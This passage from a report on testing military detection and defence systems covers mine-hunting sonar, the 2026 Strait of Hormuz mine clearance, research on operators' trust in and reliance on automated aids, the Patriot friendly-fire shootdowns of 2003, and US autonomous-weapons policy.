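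SeeByte's Neptune software can use such a map to send a vehicle back over the difficult areas at the end of its mission. Guerneve and colleagues also found that difficulty depends on the direction of view, so a full assessment needs two passes at right angles. Sand ripples, for example, cast long shadows when the sound crosses them but much shorter ones when it travels along them.

A second method sorts the seabed into types, such as flat, rippled or overgrown. Software groups three-metre squares with similar texture, and an operator labels the groups. On six simulated surveys, the method assigned squares to the right survey with 85% precision. Sonar experts also compared its labels with real images and found good agreement.

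The accuracy of the detection maps depends on how closely the simulated mines resemble real ones. Real mines collect marine growth and sink into the sediment, so a map made with clean simulated mines could overstate how well a search worked. Checking the maps would require laying inert mines on several kinds of seabed, leaving them for some months, and comparing predicted with actual detection rates.

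Accurate detection rates can still mislead if a navy averages them over a whole channel. For example, a system might detect 95% of mines on flat sand, which covers 80% of the channel, and 50% in the marine growth that covers the rest. If the mines were spread evenly, the system would detect 86% of them on average. If an enemy who knew about the weakness laid every mine in the growth, it would detect only half.

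### Who reviews the sonar record

In the systems DOT&E describes, people review the sonar data before anyone attacks a contact. With the older AN/AQS-20A, sailors removed a hard drive from the recovered craft, reviewed the images at a workstation and marked suspected mines. They then planned further missions to identify objects on the bottom and check whether contacts in the water above were still there. After those missions, they passed the remaining contacts on for neutralisation. With the AN/AQS-20C, an operator can also see some sonar information during the mission. Knifefish relies more on software, and sailors run the analysis after the vehicle returns.

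This review can catch missed mines only if sailors examine the whole recording. A supervisor could use SeeByte's technique to test how well they do this, by adding simulated mines to a recording and counting how many the sailors mark, much as clearance firms use blind seeds.

A mine-countermeasures commander directs the mission, and operators decide which contacts to pass on, but DOT&E's public reports do not identify who approves the explosive charge used to neutralise a mine. Mine hunting leaves time for that approval, unlike air defence.

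### Clearing the Strait of Hormuz

Iran said it had mined the Strait of Hormuz after its war with the United States and Israel began in February 2026. American forces started clearing a passage in April, and the U.S. Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, said that underwater drones would join them. DefenseScoop (2026) noted that the announcement did not identify the drones. *美해군, 호르무즈 해협 기뢰 제거에 해상 드론 투입*, in the Korean newspaper Asia Today, names the AN/AQS-20, Knifefish and the Mk 18 Kingfish, another underwater vehicle. If that is right, the navy deployed Knifefish to the strait after dropping it from the ship's package.

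In May, Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the US Navy, told Congress that mine clearance was "tedious and slow" and possible only in an uncontested environment (Fabey, *US Navy forces must wait for 'uncontested environment' to clear mines*). Smaller teams were nonetheless at work, mostly at night, during a four-month operation, according to a *Financial Times* account relayed by Stephen N R (2026) in *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz*. Unmanned boats and underwater vehicles searched the seabed with sonar. Divers then swam to suspected mines and attached explosive charges, though robotic craft could also destroy the mines. Britain sent a new mine-disposal system to the region in June (Schuler, 2026, *Royal Navy Deploys New Mine-Hunting Drone as 15-Nation Hormuz Coalition Takes Shape*).

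On 27 August, Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, announced that the international shipping lanes were free of Iranian mines. He credited divers, special forces and aircraft, according to Erkul Dayanc's *US CENTCOM claims shipping lanes open in Strait of Hormuz* (2026). *US says Iranian mines cleared from Strait of Hormuz*, published by Hindustan Times, reports that people familiar with allied assessments disagreed, saying the operation had not removed all of an estimated 80 to 150 mines. American officials rejected that assessment, and one person familiar with their position called the numbers outdated.

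The dispute is hard to settle because nobody outside Iran knows how many mines it laid. If Iran laid 80 mines and the operation had a 95% chance of removing each, about four would remain. With 150 mines, seven or eight would. Some of the claimed mines may never have existed, and analysts found no clear satellite evidence for some of Iran's claims. In Fox News' *U.S. Turns To Drones After Retiring Minesweepers To Reopen Strait of Hormuz*, retired Vice Admiral Kevin Donegan says searchers have to check whether a claimed minefield is real, which takes time. If there is a 50% chance that a lane contains one mine, a search with a 90% probability of detection that finds nothing reduces that chance to 9%. A second, independent search that also finds nothing reduces it to 1%.

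Safe passages are another kind of evidence. Cooper said that American forces had helped nearly 1,500 commercial vessels through the strait over several months. Maritime authorities have not confirmed any mine strikes, including Iran's claim that a supertanker hit two mines in late August. If the transits were independent, 1,500 without a strike would put the risk per transit below about 0.2%, with 95% confidence. But many of these ships followed the same southern route near Oman, so their transits are weak evidence about the rest of the strait. Some also went through before the clearance was complete, and certain mines are designed to let several ships pass before exploding.

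Iran's Revolutionary Guards have demanded "independent evidence" of the clearance, according to The Tribune's *Strait of Hormuz shipping routes cleared of Iranian sea mines*. Iran benefits from doubt about it, since fear of mines keeps ships away and can raise the insurance for a supertanker to about $10 million. Shipowners and insurers also have reasons to want such evidence. A neutral navy could supply some by laying inert mines in the lanes and then searching the lanes again, measuring how many of the inert mines its sonar missed.

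## Experiments and surveys on operators' trust

Sailors reviewing sonar recordings and analysts looking at drone pictures have to decide whether to act on the software's results. Researchers measure operators' trust in such software by giving them a questionnaire, by recording whether they accept, check or override the system's advice, or by comparing how far they rely on the system with how often it is right. Only the last method can show whether trust is well calibrated, and it requires ground truth.

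### Questionnaires

Researchers have proposed more than 60 questionnaires on trust in automation, according to Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, a guide for military testers. The Institute for Defense Analyses, which also scored the trials on former firing ranges, developed one called the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST). Respondents rate nine statements, and scores run from 1 to 7. Porter and Fealing (2022), in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, divide the statements into two groups:

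- Understanding (four statements): the respondent understands what the system should do, its limitations, its capabilities and how it carries out its tasks.
- Performance (five statements): the system helps the respondent achieve their goals, performs consistently, works the way it should, gives information they are comfortable relying on, and rarely surprises them.

Wojton, Porter and colleagues tested the TOAST scale in 2020 on one military-affiliated sample and one civilian sample. In both, the answers fell into the same two groups, and TOAST scores predicted scores on related psychological measures. This supports the claim that TOAST measures an attitude consistently, but it doesn't show that people with high scores will follow a system's advice.

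Averaging all nine answers can hide the difference between understanding a detector and believing it works well. Suppose one soldier knows exactly how poor a detector is, and gives 7 to each understanding statement and 2 to each performance statement. Another barely understands the detector but thinks it works well, and gives 2 for understanding and 6 for performance. Both average 4.2, though the second soldier is in much more danger. Testers should therefore report the understanding and performance scores separately.

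The Trust in Automation Scale, a 12-item questionnaire, is also commonly used. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) found it valid and reliable for several uses of AI, and also tested a three-item version. Razin and Alexander recommend short questionnaires when testers must repeat them during a task, and longer ones between missions.

### Counting over-reliance and under-reliance

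Researchers who observe behaviour have to distinguish an operator's reliance on a system from agreement with it. If an operator and a system are each right 90% of the time about whether an object is a mine, and their errors are independent, they will agree on 82% of objects even if the operator never looks at the system's answer. One solution is to have the operator answer first, then show the system's answer and record whether the operator switches.

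Researchers can also study how crews talk. An army study, *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, found that better-performing crews communicated more formally and used more words about seeing and hearing. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes an experiment in which flight crews given wrong automated cues followed them more often than crews with a paper checklist did, and talked less before deciding. A second crew member is a weaker safeguard if automation makes the two less likely to discuss what they see.

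To find out whether operators rely on a system at the right times, researchers sort each decision by whether the system was right and whether the operator followed it. The counts below are invented and describe an operator who sees a system's verdict of "munition" or "harmless" on each of 200 objects.

| | Operator follows | Operator overrides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System right | 144 | 16 | 160 |
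| System wrong | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Total | 168 | 32 | 200 |

Over-reliance = wrong verdicts followed ÷ all wrong verdicts = 24/40, or 60%

Under-reliance = right verdicts overridden ÷ all right verdicts = 16/160, or 10%

The system is right in 160 of 200 cases (80%), and the operator follows it in 168 (84%) but accepts 24 of its 40 errors. A tester who compared only the two percentages would wrongly conclude that the operator's trust was well calibrated. The operator corrects the other 16 errors but also overrides 16 correct verdicts, so the final decisions are right in 160 cases, the same number as the system would get right alone.

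Trying to follow the system only as often as it is right would be a poor goal. If the system is right 80% of the time and an operator who cannot tell good verdicts from bad ones follows a random 80% of them, only 68% of the decisions will be right, compared with 80% for following every verdict. An operator should override the system only when their own judgement of the object is more likely to be right.

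Testers should also separate false alarms from misses. Suppose the 40 wrong verdicts were 30 false alarms and 10 misses, and the operator caught 15 of the false alarms but only one miss. Over-reliance would be 50% for false alarms and 90% for misses. With ten misses, the tester could claim with 95% confidence only that the rate for misses was above about 61%. Measuring that rate precisely requires many more misses, but a good system makes few. Experimenters therefore often plant wrong advice, though operators who notice the extra errors may become more careful than they would be in the field.

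### Sorting cartridges with an unreliable helper

Porter and Fealing tested whether TOAST scores predict what people do when making real choices. They recruited participants online and analysed results from 294 of them. Each participant sorted pictures of full cartridges, which should go to soldiers, and empty casings, which should go to a warehouse. An automated aid called Helper was right 90% of the time for half the participants and 60% of the time for the other half.

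In the first phase, Helper announced where it would send a closed box. Its decision stood unless the participant pressed the space bar, in which case the picture appeared one second later and the participant sorted it. In the second phase, participants had to decide who would sort the next four pictures, with a penalty of 1 to 100 points for each error.

| Average TOAST score (1 to 7) | Helper right 90% of the time | Helper right 60% of the time |
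|---|---|---|
| Before using Helper | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| After the first phase | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| After the second phase | 5.3 | 5.0 |

Experience lowered trust in the worse Helper, as it should have. But trust in both versions fell in the second phase, although neither had become less accurate, possibly because errors were more noticeable in groups of four. The better Helper would make at least one error in about 34% of groups, and the worse one in 87%.

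People also became more cautious as the stakes rose, choosing to sort by hand 56% of the time when the penalty for an error was one point and 66% of the time when it was 100. Porter and Fealing then measured how strongly each participant's choices depended on the penalty. The correlation between this measure and the participant's final TOAST score was −0.03, effectively zero. A sample of 294 people would probably have been large enough to detect anything more than a weak relationship.

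Three months earlier, Porter and Fealing had recommended TOAST for predicting when operators would misuse or disuse complex systems. The experiment neither supports nor refutes that recommendation. Somebody who always used Helper and somebody who never did would both show no response to the penalty, so this measure couldn't distinguish them. A better test would compare TOAST scores with how often people accepted Helper's right and wrong decisions.

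The setting was also far from military work. Participants earned one dollar plus a bonus of up to one dollar, and 120 of the 419 people who started the experiment quit early. But the timing results are useful for planning trials. On average, participants settled into a steady pattern of use at about the fifteenth decision, and 12% never settled. If a soldier uses a new detector only five times in a demonstration, their trust may still be changing when the testers measure it.

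### When most alarms are false

The experiment with Helper counted false alarms and misses alike, so it cannot show which does more damage to operators' behaviour. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) separated the two in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, in which 32 students did a tracking task while an automated alarm helped them watch for faults. When the alarm often missed faults, the students mainly became less willing to rely on its silence. When it often sounded without a fault, they responded less to its warnings and also relied less on its silence, and their overall performance suffered more.

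Psychologists call the tendency to ignore alarms after many false ones the "cry wolf" effect. It could be serious in a search for munitions, where most alarms are false even with a good classifier. In the earlier example of ten munitions among 1,000 metal objects, fewer than one in eleven flagged objects was a munition. If a crew matched its response rate to that accuracy, investigating fewer than one in eleven alarms at random, it would on average find fewer than one of the nine or ten munitions flagged. Range-clearance teams avoid this because they have to dig up every flagged object. A convoy driver has more freedom to drive over a flagged object, and more reason to do so after stopping for thirty harmless ones.

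*False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 warnings from actual air traffic control operations that aircraft were too close together, 45% of which were false. Controllers at centres with more false warnings left more warnings unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored true ones or responded late. The controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the warning sounded.

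These controllers could check each warning against the aircraft on their own screens, whereas a driver cannot see a buried bomb. Together, the results suggest that false alarms do the most harm when operators cannot quickly check them, so a second sensor or a clear image is valuable even if it detects no additional targets. But neither study involved soldiers searching for explosives, and 32 students at a computer are weak evidence of how strong the effect would be on a dangerous road.

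### Cadets and soldiers identifying targets

Two studies published in 2026 tested how military personnel respond to AI advice on targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from an earlier study. Participants identified a target, saw advice attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

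The public switched answers most often when the advice came from a supposed AI, especially one described as highly confident. The cadets switched much less often overall. The adviser's stated confidence influenced them, but whether the adviser was a human or an AI mattered little. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) reports that cadets were less than half as likely as the public to accept a wrong answer from an AI.

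The comparison does not fully support that headline. People were not randomly assigned to receive training, and West Point selects its cadets. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, told Defense One that the cadets' training was probably not representative of the current military. Rarely switching answers also reduces over-reliance automatically. A cadet who never switched would accept no bad advice, but would also reject all correct advice that contradicted a mistake. Judging whether the cadets were better calibrated therefore also requires the under-reliance rate.

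The cadets' attention to stated confidence would also help them only if the confidence scores were accurate, and an image detector's scores may not be accurate on unfamiliar terrain.

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), researchers built a close replica of an AI system that supports targeting decisions and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They found strong evidence that personnel tended to reject the AI's advice, especially when an attack would cause high collateral damage, according to Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). This fits earlier research, summarised in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), in which people became more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rose.

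Rejecting a recommendation is not always under-reliance. An officer may accept that the system has identified a target correctly and still refuse to attack because too many civilians would die. Researchers would have to ask about the identification and the attack separately to tell this kind of refusal from under-reliance.

The Israeli participants rejected less of the AI's advice when the system explained its recommendations, which is an improvement only if the advice was right. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues had students use an automated aid to look for camouflaged soldiers in photographs. After seeing the aid make mistakes, the students distrusted even a reliable one. Explaining why the aid might make mistakes restored their trust, but it also increased their reliance on aids that did not warrant it. Razin and Alexander similarly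 warn that users may trust a system merely because it offers an explanation, without examining the explanation's content.

### The army's soldier studies

The Pentagon established the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation in 2023 to develop ways to assess whether people's trust in AI matches its performance. For this programme, an army laboratory in New Jersey studied soldiers using armed drones and four-legged robots. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes six events with 114 soldiers in total.

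| Event | Soldiers | What the soldiers did |
|---|---|---|
| Table-top exercise | 13 | Planned attacks without robots, then with the robots expected in 2030 and 2040 |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Handled four types of drone, watched live drops and heard explanations of failures |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used a simulated armed drone and robot |
| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Took part in mock battles by day and night over three weeks |
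| Engineering event | 23 | Used a robot and AI planning software in platoon exercises |
| Live fire | 24 | Dropped training rounds from drones (18 soldiers) or practised with an armed robot (6) |

The researchers gave out questionnaires before and after training and after missions. During the mock battles they lived alongside the soldiers, clipped cameras and recorders to their uniforms, and filmed them planning, fighting and reviewing the results. They then built the terrain and some of the errors they had seen into the virtual environment, where they could measure performance and reliance under controlled conditions. This sequence works well because field exercises show which problems occur, and a simulation can then repeat them for many soldiers.

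Equipment failures limited the findings from the live-fire event. The researchers had divided the drone operators into three groups so that each group would experience a different level of success, but the event ended when all three drones broke. The robot also malfunctioned, and only four of its six operators completed a round of practice.

The laboratory wrote its own questionnaire because existing ones were not about combat. Some questions asked soldiers to compare the AI with a "battle buddy". A statistical analysis grouped the answers into four factors. The first three concerned following the mission plan, danger or negligence, and comparison with a human soldier, but the fourth made little sense. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that the questionnaire might not be a clear measure of trust, and blamed some confusing questions. The analysis covered only 67 participants across three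 events, so a larger sample might produce different factors.

*Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), published by the laboratory, summarises four questionnaires, each with 10 to 140 respondents. In written answers, soldiers wanted a weapon to distinguish friends from enemies with at least 90% accuracy, and some wanted 100%. On other questionnaires, the average confidence soldiers required from an AI before acting was 70% to 80%.

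Those thresholds are hard to use. If the AI's confidence scores were accurate, it would be wrong about one in four of the targets it scored at 75%. It could still be right about more than 90% of all targets above that threshold if most scored much higher, so the two answers do not strictly conflict. But few soldiers are likely to have worked this out when they answered. The confidence questionnaires also had only 22 and 10 respondents, and Mezzacappa and colleagues advise caution about the figures.

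Many requests were more practical. In Mezzacappa (2025), *Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations*, soldiers most often asked for simple, reliable equipment that would not slow the unit down. They also wanted emergency stops and a display of the system's status, and they saw clearing routes through dangerous areas as one useful role. These answers can help engineers decide what to build, but the 2025 papers do not compare soldiers' reliance with the systems' measured accuracy, so they cannot show whether trust was well calibrated. The researchers were still analysing their recordings.

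### What officers say they would trust

In *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) used a survey experiment to test which features make officers more willing to work with AI. In October 2023, he surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the services draw future generals and admirals. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enhanced technology in a hypothetical war with a major power. The descriptions varied nine attributes at random, including how much autonomy the system had, how precise it was and who regulated it. After each description, the officer rated their trust from 1 ("strongly distrust") to 5 ("strongly trust").

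Officers trusted a system more when it was precise, when humans supervised it and when its task was non-lethal, such as collecting intelligence. They also gave higher ratings to systems that protected friendly troops, minimised civilian casualties, contributed to the mission and complied with international law. Trust fell sharply for lethal systems that acted autonomously.

The main strength of this design is that it varies the described systems' attributes at random, so if officers consistently rate supervised systems higher, the supervision is the likely cause. The survey produced more than 800 ratings from nearly 100 officers. Repeated ratings help compare attributes, because each officer's ratings can be compared with one another, but they add much less evidence about how much officers in general trust AI. Lushenko also says his convenience sample does not represent the armed forces.

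In November 2023, he repeated the survey with nearly 500 officer cadets at American universities. The cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept false positives and misidentified targets, particularly when the system contributed most to the mission. Age might explain the difference, but so might experience, since few cadets have had to answer for a mistaken attack.

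One senior officer wanted strike systems to have precision above 95%. That would not be enough for mine detection, since one of the image detectors tested on American pictures exceeded 95% precision and still missed most of the mines. Officers can set useful standards only if the questions they are asked distinguish false alarms from misses.

### From stated trust to conduct in the field

An officer rating a hypothetical system has no tired crew, deadline or incoming fire to consider, and faces no consequences for being wrong. Mezzacappa and colleagues recommend asking soldiers about particular systems they have just used, so that their answers rely less on abstract speculation. In *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues note that trust may not perfectly predict whether people use a technology or respond to its alarms, although designers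 routinely treat trust as a goal.

People can also rely on a machine they distrust. Razin and Alexander cite experiments on simulated emergencies in which people followed robots they had already seen make serious mistakes. Conversely, a soldier who praises a detector in a survey may slow down and check everything after a friend steps on a mine. To predict behavior, testers need to watch trained crews under realistic workloads, plant some errors, and record which ones the crews catch.

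Even if trust ratings accurately predicted what operators would do, they would not show that the system deserved the trust. In the cartridge experiment, participants rated their trust in Helper at about 5.5 out of 7 on average before using it. After dozens of decisions, those with the worse version still gave it 5.2, though it was right only 60% of the time and guessing would have been right half the time. Training can also lead crews to trust a system too much, as Razin and Alexander say happened with Patriot operators before the 2003 shootdowns.

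Razin and Alexander point out that vendors have an interest in maximising trust, and advise testers to measure a system's performance as well as operators' trust in it. A company can raise a system's trust score with a smoother display or a more confident tone without improving its ability to find mines. If a detector misses 60% of the mines on new ground and its operators already rate their trust in it at 6 out of 7, raising that score further would put them in more danger.

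## Human oversight and the record of rapid-response systems

An analyst with hours to look at drone pictures or sonar recordings can repeat the software's whole search, but an air-defence crew with half a minute can only approve or stop what the software has already proposed. Human oversight therefore protects against different errors in the two settings.

### Checking the alarms or repeating the search

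Suppose a site holds 100 munitions and 1,000 harmless objects. The software finds 95% of the munitions and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless objects. An analyst has the same error rates and makes mistakes independently of the software.

| Arrangement | Objects the analyst examines | Munitions found (of 100) | Harmless objects dug up (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 0 | 95 | 100 |
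| Analyst confirms the software's alarms | 195 | 90.25 | 10 |
| Analyst examines everything, and the crew digs if either flags an object | 1,100 | 99.75 | 190 |

An analyst who sees only the alarms can't catch the five munitions the software missed, and wrongly dismisses nearly five more. The analyst's review avoids 90 needless holes, which saves $13,500 at $150 each. That is about $2,800 for each extra munition left in the ground, a trade few landowners would accept. Human review of alarms makes more sense for a weapon, because each false alarm the person stops could be a friendly aircraft.

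The result in the last row holds only if the software's and the analyst's errors are independent, as with two search tools used in succession. If tall grass hides a mine from the camera, the software and an analyst looking at the same picture will both miss it. Suppose the analyst misses 5% of munitions overall but 60% of the ones the software missed. Together they would miss three munitions in 100, fewer than the five the software misses alone but twelve times the 0.25 in the table. Giving the analyst pictures from another angle or sensor would help more than asking for a second look at the same ones.

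At ten seconds per object, checking the alarms takes about half an hour and examining everything takes about three hours, which a disposal team can usually spare.

### When there are only seconds

In a rapid defence, the time for a decision is roughly

(distance at which the system classifies the threat − distance by which it must fire) ÷ speed of the threat

The table uses invented round figures for three kinds of defence. Vehicle active protection detects a rocket flying at an armoured vehicle and destroys it just before impact. A counter-drone system jams small drones or shoots them down.

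| Defence | Speed of threat | Classified at | Must fire by | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle active protection | 200 m/s | 80 m | 20 m | 0.3 seconds |
| Counter-drone gun | 40 m/s | 2 km | 800 m | 30 seconds |
| Missile defence | 1,200 m/s | 84 km | 24 km | 50 seconds |

Nobody can assess a rocket in 0.3 seconds, so the crew can only decide beforehand whether to switch on the vehicle's protection system, for example when friendly infantry are walking alongside. An operator with thirty seconds may have enough time to check one drone, but if ten arrive together, the operator has only three seconds for each.

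If an operator doesn't act in time, the outcome depends on the system's default. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two modes of the American Patriot missile-defence system. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. Suppose the system has classified a track as a hostile missile, and an operator who decides in time is right in 95% of cases. The table shows how often the system would fire if the track really was a missile, and if it was a friendly aircraft.

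| Decisions made in time | Fires at missile, semi-automatic | Fires at missile, automatic | Fires at friendly aircraft, semi-automatic | Fires at friendly aircraft, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| 60% | 57% | 97% | 3% | 43% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 99.5% | 0.5% | 90.5% |

The choice between semi-automatic and automatic mode matters only when the crew has too little time to decide. Semi-automatic mode then lets missiles through, while automatic mode shoots down friendly aircraft. If a crew could decide in time in only 10% of cases, it would be supervising automatic mode in name only, because the software's classification would determine nearly every outcome.

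### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot's radar tracks objects in the air, and its software classifies them as aircraft or as particular kinds of missile. According to MIT Technology Review, the system also exchanges coded signals with friendly aircraft, a method called identification friend or foe (IFF).

Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. A contractor's engineer told him that the automatic mode's engagement logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and tracks are easier to confuse. Early studies found Patriot's algorithms too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. When the army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised against using automatic mode.

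That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missile engagements were too fast and complex for people to control each step. Hawley heard several accounts of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no shootdowns followed, and the army came to trust the automatic mode. In 1992 he wrote an unpublished paper warning against that trust. An investigator of the 2003 shootdowns later told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened".

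Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. The first was a British Tornado, whose two airmen died. The system had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the rules allowed batteries to fire at such missiles in self-defence. The public summary of a Defense Science Board inquiry (2005) doesn't give the battery's mode, but describes Patriot's operating protocol in the war as "largely automatic".

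Commanders then wanted a second look before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode against ballistic missiles but put the launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. On 2 April, Patriot reported an incoming ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers made ready, intending only to prepare for a possible launch. He either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure, and the first available launcher fired.

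Konaev and colleagues write that Patriot classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In Hawley's account, Patriot was tracking a missile that did not exist, and investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. The interceptor's own seeker searched for the missile and found the F/A-18. If Hawley is right, better recognition of aircraft might not have helped, because there was no object behind the original track to recognise.

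The board's summary doesn't give the time available to either crew, and later writers disagree about whether the crews should have stopped the engagements. Razin and Alexander say that both crews had the time and the means to examine the tracks and either cancel the launch or destroy the interceptor in flight, but that their training taught them to trust the system. An army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not ended the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this hindsight, since the crews had done what the army trained them to do.

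Hawley has the better argument about blame. The tactical director didn't mean to order a launch, so he could knowingly have stopped the engagement only while the interceptor was in flight. The abort button was of little use to him then because he had no reason to doubt the target.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to obtain authorisation, so the order, in Hawley's words, "took Patriot out of the fight". The restriction did no harm because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to stop, but commanders could not have known that in advance.

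### What the inquiries found

Over 30 days, Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its defended areas. The Defense Science Board counted eight successful interceptions and one probable one, and called the missile defence a substantial success. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, or more than 4,000 for each missile.

The two wrongful engagements amount to only one per 20,500 sorties, but they made up 18% of Patriot's eleven engagements. The difference comes from the same base-rate effect that makes most flagged objects on a firing range harmless. The board pointed out that with some 60 batteries deployed, Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely failure could happen.

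The board identified three shortfalls. The IFF equipment performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Air-defence systems did not reliably share information, so a battery could be "very much alone", and its link to battalion headquarters was sometimes weak. Patriot's software, displays and procedures were better suited to a heavy missile attack than to airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. The board recommended fixing the IFF equipment, creating safe return corridors for aircraft, and giving operators more oversight and control.

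An army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) went further and recommended operating the system manually. It also urged the army to avoid "autonomous fire units", which in air defence usually means batteries that have lost contact with higher headquarters.

Hawley put more weight on training. After 1991, the army had used less experienced crews and given them less training. Trainees practised fixed drills until they qualified, and learned little about recognising when the system was wrong. After 2003, the army added oversight of engagement decisions, introduced training scenarios based on the shootdowns, and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But it did not lengthen training substantially, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became proficient.

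He also reports that similar incidents had occurred in some operational tests before 2003, and that they continued in later tests of software upgrades, especially when events departed from the script. The fixes had therefore not ended the problem by the time he wrote in 2017.

*Machine Failing* (2024) compares the Patriot cases with other military accidents, including the American cruiser USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. It also covers the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John McCain and an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations also found problems with the ship's navigation software. The navy's own review criticised designers for adding automation without considering how it would affect operators trained on older equipment. The collision did not involve target identification, but as in the Patriot cases,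 operators were readily blamed for a badly designed interface.

### Testing a defence that fires within seconds

According to the Federation of American Scientists, the 2012 version of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons defined an "unintended engagement" as the use of force that harms people or objects the operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. The policy listed jamming, false signals and decoys among the possible causes.

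A test for such errors has to include many objects that the system should not shoot. Razin and Alexander report that Patriot's testing before the 2003 war included a few interceptions of target aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft in tracking exercises, and hundreds of simulated aircraft trajectories. Many wartime flights had features that none of these tests included.

Suppose the software had handled 500 simulated trajectories correctly, without a single error. Testers could then have claimed, with 95% confidence, only that it would wrongly engage fewer than 0.6% of aircraft. At that rate, 41,000 sorties would produce about 246 wrongful engagements. To have a 95% chance of none, Patriot would have needed an error rate of about one in 800,000 sorties, and demonstrating that would take about 2.4 million error-free trials.

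Simulation can supply the numbers, but only for situations its programmers have thought of. They can easily leave out a ghost track caused by interference between several real radars. Testers can reduce the problem by feeding the system recordings from crowded exercises and having a separate team invent tracks that neither the developers nor the crew have seen.

Live tests can check whether a simulation resembles reality. In one flight test described by DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, Patriot engaged its targets amid debris from another system's interception, and its methods for handling debris worked normally. This is a useful test of harmless clutter, though debris does not behave like a friendly aircraft. In the same test, a ship-based defence failed to intercept its own target. DOT&E had recommended in its fiscal 2012 report that Patriot be able to engage missiles that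 earlier defences missed, and it criticised the organisers for not setting up the test that way.

Testers also need to measure the crew's contribution separately. They can insert false tracks at unpredictable moments and record the time from each track's appearance to the last moment an operator could have stopped the shot. Averaging these times can mislead. If half the tracks allow 50 seconds and half allow two, the average is 26 seconds, which may seem long enough for a check that is impossible in half the cases. Trials should run late in long shifts as well as at the start. An army general described the problem to Hawley's laboratory as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic.

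The crew's scores on real missiles matter just as much, because a crew that cancelled every engagement would avoid shooting down friendly aircraft but would not stop any missiles.

How a defensive system should behave when it loses communications depends on its type. A battery that loses contact with headquarters might fire only at missiles heading straight for it, since it can no longer ask whether a distant track is friendly. An active-protection system on a vehicle has to keep working without a link, because holding fire would leave the crew undefended. Testers can cut the link before a track appears, during classification and after an operator approves a shot, to check that the system behaves as intended each time.

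Wrongful engagements are so rare that service records may eventually be more informative than any trial, but only if the military collects them. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a review of ten Pentagon AI projects by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the systems after deployment.

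### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on weapons that select their own targets is *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It covers the development and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, including armed platforms with people aboard.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. This includes systems that an operator can override, so Patriot in automatic mode qualifies. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected.

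Both kinds must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". The directive doesn't require a person to approve every shot, and the appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation. Developers must show through realistic testing that the system works as expected against an enemy who adapts. The system must also complete engagements within the time, area and other limits its commanders intend, and if it can't, it must stop or ask for further instructions. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform loses communications, it may not start selecting new targets on its own.

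Autonomous weapons normally need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts several groups from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases or vehicles against sudden or saturation attacks, if they target only equipment;
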